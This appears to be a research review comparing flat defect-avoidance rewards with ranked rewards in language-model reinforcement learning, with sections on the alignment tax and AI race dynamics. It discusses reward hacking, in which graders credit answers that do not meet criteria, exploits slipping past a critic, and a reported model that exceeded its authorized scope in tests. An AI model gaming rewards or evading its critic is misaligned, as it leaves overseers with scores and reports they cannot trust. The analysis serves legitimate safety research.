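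Leaving out the wrong answers also hurts performance. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge whether code is correct, finds that training on correct samples alone scores about 12.6 points lower than GRPO. The evidence better supports making penalties most of the training signal than all of it.

### Tasks the model can barely do

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, suspected that penalties work only when a model is already good at the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on mathematics and, separately, on logic puzzles. Their standard of comparison was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that learns from both correct and wrong answers. The scores, in percent, include MATH500 (a selection of MATH problems), SynLogic (35 types of logic puzzle) and Operation (a set of reasoning tasks based on unfamiliar rules):

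| Model and test | Before training | Wrong answers only | Correct answers only | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

Qwen learned almost as much mathematics from penalties alone as from DAPO. It learned nothing from penalties alone on SynLogic, but DAPO raised the score there to 42.6, so the puzzles were learnable.

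Penalties alone seem to help less when the model is rarely right. Suppose training eliminates a wrong answer that the model gave 10% of the time and spreads its probability proportionally over the other answers. A model that was right 60% of the time would then be right 67% of the time, but one that was right 1.5% of the time would still be right less than 1.7% of the time, because nearly all of the freed probability would go to other wrong answers. On such a task, a single correct answer is much more informative because it shows the model what to repeat.

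The set-up may have contributed to the failure. Wu and colleagues seem to have kept DAPO's comparison within groups. If one answer in eight is correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of only about −0.4, and a group with no correct answers provides no training signal. With only wrong answers, this comparison would have cancelled every penalty, so Zhu and colleagues turned it off and gave each wrong answer an advantage of −1. Larger penalties might therefore have made some difference on the puzzles, but they still would not have shown the model a solution.

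Wu and colleagues measure a model's prior ability by its pass@*k* before training, but this doesn't perfectly predict how well penalties alone will work. They class Llama as weak in mathematics, yet it gained 4.4 points there from penalties alone, compared with 6.1 from DAPO. They class it as strong on Operation, where it gained less than half as much from penalties alone as from DAPO.

Memorized test problems may also explain the success in mathematics. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B the first 80% of each MATH500 problem, it completed 40% of them word for word. They argue that leakage can't be the whole explanation, because penalties also helped on Operation, where they found no sign of it.

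Earlier work on multiple-choice questions also suggests that wrong answers mainly bring out knowledge that a model already has. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a model on correct answers and another on wrong ones, then picked the option to which the first copy gave a high probability and the second a low one. On school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 60% before this training, 66% after training on correct answers and 81% with the second copy added. Most of the increase came within the first few hundred wrong answers, and using the original model in place of the first copy gave similar results. They reason that so few examples can't contain much of the missing information, so the model must have had it already. Plausible wrong answers improved accuracy more than absurd ones. However, the method only ranks given options and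 can't easily be used to generate text.

### Results on other models

All the models that Zhu and colleagues trained came from the Qwen family, and the result didn't hold even for all models related to it. Tang and colleagues trained three models for 300 steps with penalties only, correct answers only, or DAPO:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues had also used, improved with either half alone but improved more with both. Penalties alone matched DAPO at pass@32 and did not exceed it.
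- Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without further training, made no steady progress with penalties alone and began to write garbled text. With correct answers alone, it learned to guess the final answer without working through the problem.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to imitate a stronger reasoning model, got worse with either half alone and improved only with both.

Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to how penalties redistribute probability. Each penalty lowers the probability of tokens that the model often writes, and over many updates some of that probability moves to irrelevant tokens. Without correct answers to reinforce, training does not move the model back toward text that works. A defect-avoidance reward in ordinary GRPO training does not have this particular weakness, because it also reinforces clean outputs.

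### Are mistakes easier to list than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, offers a general theory of why penalties can be enough. The position paper has no new experiments and cites the result by Zhu and colleagues as evidence. Cheng argues that preferences can't be fully specified, because which of two answers is better depends on who is asking, what they already know and how they weigh accuracy against brevity or tone, and these factors interact. Cheng treats mistakes as discrete. For example, the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany is false whoever asks, and a reader can check it without deciding what an ideal answer would look like.

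Cheng then argues that prohibitions converge. Each one permanently removes some answers from the allowed set, so in theory the answers left after enough prohibitions are approximately acceptable. Comparisons don't accumulate this way, because people may prefer answer A in one situation and answer B in another. Cheng also blames comparisons for sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with their users. Raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and training on their choices teaches the model to agree.

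Adding prohibitions can only shrink the set of allowed answers, but a smaller set is not necessarily better. A model will converge on acceptable answers only if every unacceptable answer breaks some prohibition. Suppose 60% of a model's answers contain a false or dangerous statement, 30% contain only true and harmless statements but leave out something the user needs, and 10% are good. If every rule against false and dangerous statements is perfectly enforced, three quarters of the remaining answers are still inadequate.

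Adding a rule against omitting anything important would close this gap, but the rule is hard to reduce to a finite list. An answer about a painkiller may need to mention kidney disease for one patient and a blood thinner for another. To recognize an omission, a critic has to work out what a good answer for that patient would contain, and Cheng considers this kind of judgment impossible to specify.

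Many defects also depend on context, while Cheng describes prohibitions as stable and independent of one another. Code that deletes a customer's records is a catastrophic bug in a billing job but required in a tool for closing accounts. Rules can also conflict. "Mention every serious side effect" and "stay under 100 words" are both reasonable, but for some drugs, together they rule out every answer.

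Mathematics, the source of Cheng's best-known evidence, doesn't fit the theory well either. A problem whose answer is 42 has one correct answer and infinitely many wrong ones, so the correct answer is easier to specify. The penalizing program finds mistakes by comparing each response with that answer. Wu and colleagues could also reliably identify wrong solutions to the logic puzzles, but penalizing them did not lead Qwen to the right ones.

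The theory is more convincing for a narrower class of defects, such as false statements, contradictions and formatting errors, which a critic can often check one at a time. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone may be hard to define through prohibitions. The paper proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and learning the rest from preferences. Under that division, a model would learn from preferences how to choose between a patch whose billing job takes fifty minutes and one whose job takes two, because neither patch contains an error that Cheng would prohibit.

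## What is lost when acceptable answers are not ranked?

A flat reward, which scores all acceptable answers equally, stops improving a model's answers once they pass, so the loss is largest where the best answers are worth much more than passing ones. A reward that ranks the best answers correctly can recover much of that value, but if it ranks them wrongly, continued training can make the model's answers worse than they would be under a flat reward.

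### The loss in numbers

An answer's quality percentile is the share of the base policy's answers to the same prompt that are worse. The base policy averages 0.5. If the critic passes the best quarter of answers and training conditions the base policy on passing, the trained model draws evenly from the percentiles between 0.75 and 1, so it averages 0.875. Its KL divergence from the base policy is log 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Further training brings no improvement, because every answer already passes.

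Now let the reward equal the percentile. By the formula for π*, training multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile *u* by a factor proportional to *e*^(*u*/*b*), and the average percentile becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-e^{-1/b}} - b$$

With *b* = 0.092, the model reaches 0.908 at a divergence of 1.39 from the base policy, the same divergence as under the flat reward. With *b* = 0.02, it reaches 0.98 at a divergence of 2.91.

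The flat reward falls 0.105 short of that last figure. Ranking at the same divergence would recover 0.033 of this, and the other 0.072 comes from stopping there. A stricter critic would remove most of the shortfall without ranking anything. If it passed only the best 5.4% of answers, the flat reward would reach 0.973 at a divergence of 2.91. But the critic would have to find a defect in all the other answers, including many that most reviewers would call good.

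Percentiles understate the loss when a few answers are far better than the rest. Suppose an answer's value is 1/√*s*, where *s* is the share of the base policy's answers that are at least as good. The median answer is then worth 1.4, an answer at the 99th percentile is worth 10, and the best answer in ten thousand is worth 100.

| Reward | KL divergence | Average percentile | Average value | Largest increase for any answer |
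|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0 | 0.500 | 2.0 | none |
| Flat, best quarter passes | 1.39 | 0.875 | 4.0 | 4 times |
| Ranked | 1.39 | 0.908 | 5.8 | 11 times |
| Flat, best 5.4% pass | 2.91 | 0.973 | 8.6 | 18 times |
| Ranked | 2.91 | 0.980 | 12.5 | 50 times |

On this scale, passing the best quarter of answers loses about two thirds of the value in the bottom row, although the average percentile is only 11% lower. If all passing answers were equally valuable, the flat reward would lose nothing.

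The last column shows the loss of safety that comes with the extra value. If the top-ranked answer is really an exploit, ranking can make it 50 times as common, compared with 4 times under the flat reward.

Someone using the flat-trained model could also recover the lost quality after training by drawing 12 answers and keeping the best. This raises the average percentile to 0.98 but takes 12 times the computation. The risk remains, because the user still needs a way to rank the answers, and the top-ranked one becomes up to 48 times as common as under the base policy.

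### When the training signal runs out

GRPO gets no reward signal from a group in which every answer passes, even if one answer is better than the rest. If a group of eight billing patches contains seven copies of the 600-line patch and one fifteen-line patch, the model learns nothing from the better patch under a flat reward. If the reward were minus the runtime, the fifteen-line patch would get an advantage of +2.6 and the others −0.4.

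*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes how the set of useful prompts shrinks as the model masters the easy ones and keeps failing the hard ones. The reward curve then flattens, and a developer may conclude that the model has learned all it can when in fact the prompts have stopped providing a training signal.

Rubrics delay this problem but don't remove it. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B alternately to answer prompts and to write the rubrics for them. On 100 test prompts, every answer in a group got the same reward in 27% to 32% of groups up to step 800, and in 44% at step 1,000. The model's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 at step 500 to 61.0 at step 1,000. Some of these ties may have been harmless, since nearly identical answers also get identical rewards.

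It is unclear how much difference in quality such ties hide. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trained a model on open-ended medical questions, and the share of groups with exact ties rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. By then, 85% of the ties were at the maximum score. A second judge compared answers within 847 tied groups and found a usable preference in only 90. The judge may have missed real differences, but the result suggests many tied answers were about equally good.

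Ties also occur below the maximum score, because two answers can meet different criteria and earn the same number of points. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replaced the point total with an estimate of quality based on which criteria an answer met, which removed many of these ties. Their model met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria, averaged over four datasets, and gained 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hardest criteria in medicine and science. These gains are at most suggestive, because the new score differs from the old one in more than its ties and they trained each version only once.

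### Why errors at the top matter most

Zhang and colleagues give a theorem about what happens when a reward ranks answers imperfectly. They compare an answer's true quality with the score that training uses, and assume that both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let *g*(*u*) be the true quality of the answer whose score is *u*. The trained model's average true quality is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/b}\,du}{b\,(e^{1/b}-1)}$$

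The exponential gives almost all the weight to high scores. With *b* = 0.02, the top tenth of scores accounts for more than 99% of the average. At this value of *b*, the result depends on how well the reward distinguishes excellent answers from good ones, and confusing bad answers with mediocre ones does almost no harm. The KL divergence does not depend on *g*, so a developer who monitors only the divergence cannot tell when the ranking is wrong.

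They also calculate how quality changes with optimization pressure for several kinds of reward error. If the reward reverses the order of the best answers, quality looks acceptable at small divergences and then collapses. But quality still approaches the optimum at moderate divergences when the reward correctly ranks only a small share of top answers, such as the best 10%, and gets the rest wrong.

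The theorem assumes that no two answers tie, so it doesn't apply directly to a flat reward, but its setting can still be used to compare flat and ranked rewards. Suppose a reward correctly separates the best quarter of answers from the rest but ranks that quarter in reverse. As pressure increases, average quality peaks at about 0.81 and then falls toward 0.75. A flat reward that passes the same quarter gives 0.875 because it doesn't rank the answers within it. A reward that reverses only the best tenth does better than the flat one even under extreme pressure, where its average approaches 0.90. Ranking the best quarter at random gives the same average as not ranking it.

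In this model, a developer gains from ranking the top answers only if the ranking is better than chance. An average percentile also doesn't measure how much damage a bad answer does. If a patch that deletes customer records gets the highest reward, the loss is far greater than one would expect from its low percentile.

### Rubrics that separate great answers

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on prompts about health and finance. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt without seeing any answers, then refined it by comparing pairs of answers, as described earlier. The pairs came from a fairly good model in some versions and a much stronger one in others. The most elaborate version used four pairs drawn from 16 leading models. During training, a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked answers against the criteria.

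They measured the share of prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to that of Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. They also used two benchmarks with criteria written by professionals, HealthBench for medicine and PRBench for finance:

| Rubric used in training | Health, win rate | HealthBench | Finance, win rate | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% | 0.174 |
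| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Revised with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Revised with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Revised with four varied great pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

In one of their examples, a girl who has had repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye now has chills and double vision. Two answers correctly diagnose a blood clot in a large vein behind the eye and call it an emergency. Each scores 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. The revised rubric also gives points for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of the answers does. That answer scores 25 out of 27, and the other scores 22.

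As with the billing patch, a critic who knew what was missing could call it a defect, and the better answer would then score higher under a flat reward. So some of the gain in the table probably comes from what the rubric's writer learned by reading strong answers, and a defect-avoidance reward could use that knowledge too. The experiment compares coarse rubrics with finer ones and has no version with a flat reward.

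The win rates also depend on GPT-4.1, which both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately, to keep disagreements between writer and judge from affecting the comparison, but it means the model was trained to meet criteria written by its own judge. This is a reason for caution, because win rates can rise without a higher benchmark score. In a side experiment, they added answers from a stronger model to the training data of a conventional reward model, and the resulting win rate in health rose from 26.8% to 30.7% while the HealthBench score stayed at about 0.30. With the refined rubrics, HealthBench and PRBench scores did rise, so GPT-4.1's preferences can't explain all of the improvement.

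Even the refined rubrics didn't rank strong answers very accurately. On pairs of strong answers, they agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% for the first rubrics. Ties count as errors here, so a score below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. On pairs of weaker answers, agreement was 69.8%.

Longer training exposed the errors that remained. With the first rubrics, or rubrics revised with a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell rapidly. With the most refined rubrics, the decline came much later. A flat reward would avoid a decline caused by misranking acceptable answers, but it would also prevent the improvement that came before it.

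### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a rising rubric score is false. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small openly available model, on medical and science questions. A grader model decided which criteria each answer met, with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. Three leading models from different companies regraded the answers for evaluation only.

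Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit, and counted a credit as wrong if all three judges found that the answer didn't meet the criterion. With the weak grader, the share of wrong new credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, the share in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%.

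The results on HealthBench split the same way. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving to the end. *MetaRubric* (2026) similarly reports that Qwen3-8B's training reward rose while its scores from three stronger judges fell. The paper's graders sometimes gave high marks on a criterion when the answer contained none of the required information.

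The graders that Mahmoud and colleagues studied made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit for meeting part of a requirement, for implying something the answer had to state, and for covering the right topic without making the required point. A critic in a defect-avoidance reward could make the same mistakes by overlooking an omission. The flat reward limits their effect only after an answer passes, because a passing answer can't earn a higher reward.

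Training with a stronger grader didn't make the answers better overall. In medicine, the three judges preferred the resulting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the model from before this training on 78.4% of prompts. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

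Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics were unbalanced. They sorted nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check for the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

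This explanation rests on correlations, as they acknowledge. They didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance, and they ran each setup only once. *ConRub-Med* offers more direct evidence, because it compares scoring that only gives credit with scoring that also subtracts points for incorrect content. Subtracting points lowered training rewards (about 0.75, against 0.78 to 0.80), but it raised the average on medical benchmarks from 49.3 to 51.5 and made answers shorter. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that item-by-item credit led models to collect points by writing needlessly long answers.

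These findings support part of the case for defect-avoidance rewards, which penalize false claims and give nothing for padding. But only completeness improved under the presence-heavy rubrics, and it is the quality that a critic looking only for errors is least likely to encourage.

### Where the loss is small

The loss is small when a task has a clear standard and meeting it is all that matters, as in the mathematics problems discussed earlier and some programming tasks. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a reward of 1 for passing every test, and 0 otherwise, with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. They trained three models on programming problems and tested them on 403 new ones. Qwen3-4B solved 46.4% of the new problems on the first attempt with the pass/fail reward and 44.2% with the graded one.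 For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained with GRPO, the figures were 40.6% and 40.9%. The two trained versions of that model had the same outcome on 97% of the training problems.

The graded reward did supply more information, since nearly half of the scores in groups with differing rewards lay strictly between 0 and 1. But the share of tests passed poorly measured how close a program was to being correct. A brute-force program can pass most tests with no prospect of passing the rest, while a nearly correct one can fail many tests because of one small mistake.

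This reward ranks only failing programs, so the experiment doesn't show what a developer would gain by ranking programs that pass. The benchmarks couldn't measure that gain either, because they give a barely adequate program the same score as an elegant one. The result applies to code whose only purpose is to pass its tests, and the billing job has other purposes.

### Where the loss is large

Research and engineering problems often have no point at which a solution is good enough. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on one unsolved problem at a time, solely to find one solution better than any known. The reward was zero for an invalid solution and otherwise increased with the solution's quality. For a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, the reward was the inverse of its running time.

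In one kernel competition, the best human entry took 4,531 microseconds on an A100 processor, and the trained model's took 2,198. On the newer H100, the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds and the model's took 1,161. A reward that only checked whether a kernel worked would have given all four the same score. The gain was much smaller in a past programming contest, where the model beat the best human score of 566,997 by 65 points.

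Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that even an ordinary reward that rises with performance favored the best solutions too little. Cutting a kernel's running time from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds may take a breakthrough, but it barely changes the reward, and a model trained to do well on average may keep producing safe solutions. They therefore gave the best attempts exponentially more weight in training. They generated 25,600 attempts per problem and needed only one to succeed, so a policy that usually failed would have been acceptable.

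They had unusually reliable measures of success. A computer can time a kernel and check its output, and experts or competition organizers reviewed the solutions. With measures this reliable, the top-ranked answers are probably the best ones, so most of the value lost under a flat reward is real.

It seems likely that a great deal is also lost in design and strategy, though this rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Two plans for entering a new market can both be arithmetically sound, legal and within budget, yet one may earn ten times as much as the other. Nobody can measure that difference during training, because the results take years to appear. A developer who wants to rank the plans has to rely on a judge's prediction, and the judge may score a persuasive plan above a profitable one. So although the flat reward gives up the most value on such tasks, a ranking reward may recover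 little of it.

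## Would the cost push developers toward outcome-maximizing rewards?

The loss in capability would probably push developers toward outcome-maximizing rewards on open-ended tasks, if customers can see the drop in quality and rival developers don't share it. A drop of about two points on a widely used capability index would erase a typical lead, but nobody has measured how much a defect-avoidance reward lowers a model's score on that index. Outcome-maximizing rewards also have drawbacks, which may outweigh their benefits on some tasks.

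### The competitive argument

Suppose a developer trains with a defect-avoidance reward and gets a weaker model. Customers and investors notice. Rivals train with rewards that keep rising, so their models don't have the same weakness. The developer loses business and gives up the flat reward, along with whatever safety it provided. Each step holds only under certain conditions:

| Step | What has to be true |
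|---|---|
| The flat reward produces a weaker model | Acceptable answers differ a lot in value, and another reward can rank them better than chance |
| Customers and investors notice | The difference shows in their own work or in published tests, and price or speed doesn't outweigh it |
| Rivals avoid the cost | No rule or agreement binds them, and their own rewards don't cause equally expensive failures |
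| The developer drops the flat reward | It can't make up the loss in another way, such as more computation per answer |

The argument fails at its first step for programming problems where only passing the tests counts, because Li, Liu and colleagues found that pass/fail training did about as well as graded training. Every step could hold for the billing job. The customer who receives the 600-line patch has a job that finishes on time and no reason to complain. But if an engineer there tries a rival's model and gets a job that finishes in two minutes, the difference is easy to see, because the slower patch uses an extra 292 hours of machine time a year.

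### Performance, development and delay

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, distinguishes three disadvantages of aligning a model, which he calls taxes. A performance tax is capability lost compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the extra researcher time, computation and human feedback that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay in getting the model ready for release. He discusses alignment methods in general, not defect-avoidance rewards.

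The main drawback of a defect-avoidance reward would be lower performance, which would affect every answer the model gives. The development cost need not differ much, because training on open-ended work needs a critic or grader with either kind of reward. A flat top also adds no obvious delay. Leike says that development expense and delay, by contrast with lost performance, can shrink relative to the whole. He guesses that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, added 5–20% to the cost of developing GPT-3, and that most of this expense doesn't grow with the size of the model. Alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because OpenAI could reuse code and data.

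Leike proposes measuring the alignment tax by the extra computation an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. In the earlier example with percentiles, a flat-trained model needed 12 answers to match one trained on a ranking, which is a tax of 1,100%. If only one task in a hundred is like this and the rest need no extra computation, the average tax is 11%. Leike thinks even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers.

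Leike's example of a market reacting to such a tax is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with safety restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely. He notes that the products differed in other ways too, so the restrictions may not be the reason.

Even a monopolist would have some reason to abandon a costly reward. A weaker model is worth less to customers, a high development cost discourages investment, and each day of delay loses sales.

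But alignment can also make a model more useful. Human evaluators preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. This is a negative performance tax, but it doesn't show that a flat reward would have one. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's preferences between answers, so its reward could rank one acceptable answer above another, which a flat reward can't do.

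Leike expects performance taxes to matter much less when a developer uses AI systems for alignment research, because those systems don't have to win customers. If the research would normally cost 1% of the budget for a new model, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable there. A developer might then keep a defect-avoidance reward for its internal research models after dropping it from its products. Leike adds that the next generation of models must not have a much higher tax than the current one, or the taxes would compound.

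### Google DeepMind's judgment on limited optimization

Google DeepMind has considered satisficers and quantilizers and does not expect them to be worth the loss in performance. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) discuss them among ways to keep a system from exploiting a flawed reward even when nobody detects the exploit in training. Finding an exploit is supposed to take more optimization than finding the intended behavior, so limiting optimization might prevent it. They object that such agents would incur "a significant performance cost", because the limit restricts planning and execution equally on harmless and dangerous tasks.

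A defect-avoidance reward acts during training. Unlike a limit on what an agent does while it works, it leaves the finished model free to plan as hard as it can. It reduces capability more on some tasks than others, and hardly at all on tasks with a single correct result. The freedom to plan weakens the safety case, though, because a model that plans without limit can plan how to get a flaw past the critic.

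Shah and colleagues consider two other kinds of limit more promising. One is to train an agent to act as if it were unsure which world it is in. Under a rule called minimax regret, the agent acts as though an adversary will choose the situation in which it has the most room to improve, which discourages overconfidence. The purest forms of this also reduce performance a lot, but the researchers think better versions could keep the benefit. The other is to shorten the period over which training rewards results and combine this with an overseer's approval of each step. Of the methods they discuss in this part of the paper, only that combination had been tested in frontier systems, so their verdict on satisficers and quantilizers is a forecast.

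Their general advice on safety tradeoffs applies more directly to a reward design. They recommend measuring the tradeoff on tasks as close as possible to real use, then improving the performance of the safer design. They also favor methods that fit easily into existing training, because they think very capable systems could arrive by 2030. A defect-avoidance reward would fit, since a developer could introduce it by changing how training uses the grader's scores.

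### What two points are worth

The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI reports that the rate increased from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterward.

New models don't lead for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) confirms that the longest leads were about a year, for GPT-4, and just over three months, for OpenAI's o1. At 14 or 15 points a year, the best score rises by about two points in seven weeks. A change in training that lowered a new model's score by two points would therefore set it back about seven weeks, about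 as long as the median lead.

In Epoch's data, 12 models have successively broken the record since o1-mini set it in September 2024, by a median of 2.2 points. Five of the 12 would have missed the record if they had scored two points lower. The latest record holder, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points.

Nobody has measured how many points a model would lose under a defect-avoidance reward, so two points is only an illustration. A loss that small might also be hard to detect from a single model's score, because Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three points either way. A developer could detect it more easily by training two versions of the same model and comparing them on the same tasks.

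The index may also understate the loss that matters to customers. Many benchmarks only check whether an answer is right, so a model could keep its score and still write the fifty-minute billing job. But a lower score wouldn't necessarily drive a developer out of the market. In August 2026, xAI, Google and Meta all released models that scored five to seven points below Fable 5. Customers also care about price, speed and how well a model fits their existing software. Losing the top position would matter most to a developer that sells its model as the best available.

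### How much safety a lead can pay for

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives a simple rule for how much capability a leading developer will sacrifice for safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is a success with probability *s* and a disaster otherwise.

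A success is worth 1 to the winning team and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team wins and chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. A smaller lead or greater enmity means fewer precautions.

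Suppose full use of a defect-avoidance reward lowers a developer's capability by two index points, and the developer leads its rival by 0.8 points. At *e* = 1, it gives up only 0.8 points for safety, perhaps by using the reward on just 40% of its training tasks. At *e* = 0.5, it gives up 1.6 points, because the rival has less to gain from cutting its own precautions to overtake. With a two-point lead, it could use the reward fully in either case.

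The formulas also show how the number of teams and their information affect the risk. With *µ* = 1, so that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the whole range of capability, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
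| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These numbers follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. They depend heavily on *µ*. If capability counts four times as much (*µ* = 4), the 67% for two fully informed teams with maximal enmity falls to 23%. So a developer is more likely to keep a precaution when it would gain less by dropping it, and the argument again depends on how much capability is lost with the flat reward, which has not been measured.

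In the model, developers choose their precautions once and one of them wins, whereas real AI developers release new systems every few months and can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms always race when that risk is low, and hold back without a government requiring it when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

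For example, suppose racing together would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year, and safety advances at half their top speed. Keeping pace with safety then raises profits by 5% a year, so both firms are better off holding back if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5% a year. They may still race when the risk is somewhat higher, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind and doesn't stop its rival from creating the risk.

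This result gives limited support for keeping a defect-avoidance reward. It depends on a disaster that hits both firms, but most of the failures the reward might prevent, such as a patch that deletes a customer's records, hurt only one developer and its customers. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until release. A developer's reward is similarly hidden, because customers and competitors see the model's answers but not the scores used to train it. A company could therefore abandon a defect-avoidance reward without anyone outside knowing.

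Armstrong and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite about information, since the teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A team with that information can see how thin its lead is, and no team can respond to a rival's later move. The model by Fudenberg and Koh fits repeated releases better, because a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, which makes speeding up less attractive.

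A developer that has fallen behind may be the most likely to give up a safer reward. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which the unsafe option was faster. They chose it more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. The players were not running companies, but the result agrees with one version of Armstrong's model, in which each team knows only its own capability and weaker teams take fewer precautions.

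### What developers did in 2026

The public decisions that AI developers made about safety in 2026 are mixed evidence of how much commercial cost they were willing to accept for safety in general. None of those decisions concerned defect-avoidance rewards.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the rule in the race model, where a leader gives up some of its lead to improve safety.

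In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI accepted this delay at a time when a typical lead lasted about seven weeks. But a delay is easier to accept than a permanent loss of performance, because it ends when the model is ready. A flat reward that lowered performance by two points would put every future model about seven weeks behind.

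The shelving was also a response to a visible failure. A defect-avoidance reward is a precaution against exploits that perhaps nobody has seen yet, and managers would have to defend a measurable loss by pointing to harms that didn't happen. OpenAI's decision is therefore better evidence that developers will accept losses to fix a known problem than that they will accept them to prevent an unknown one.

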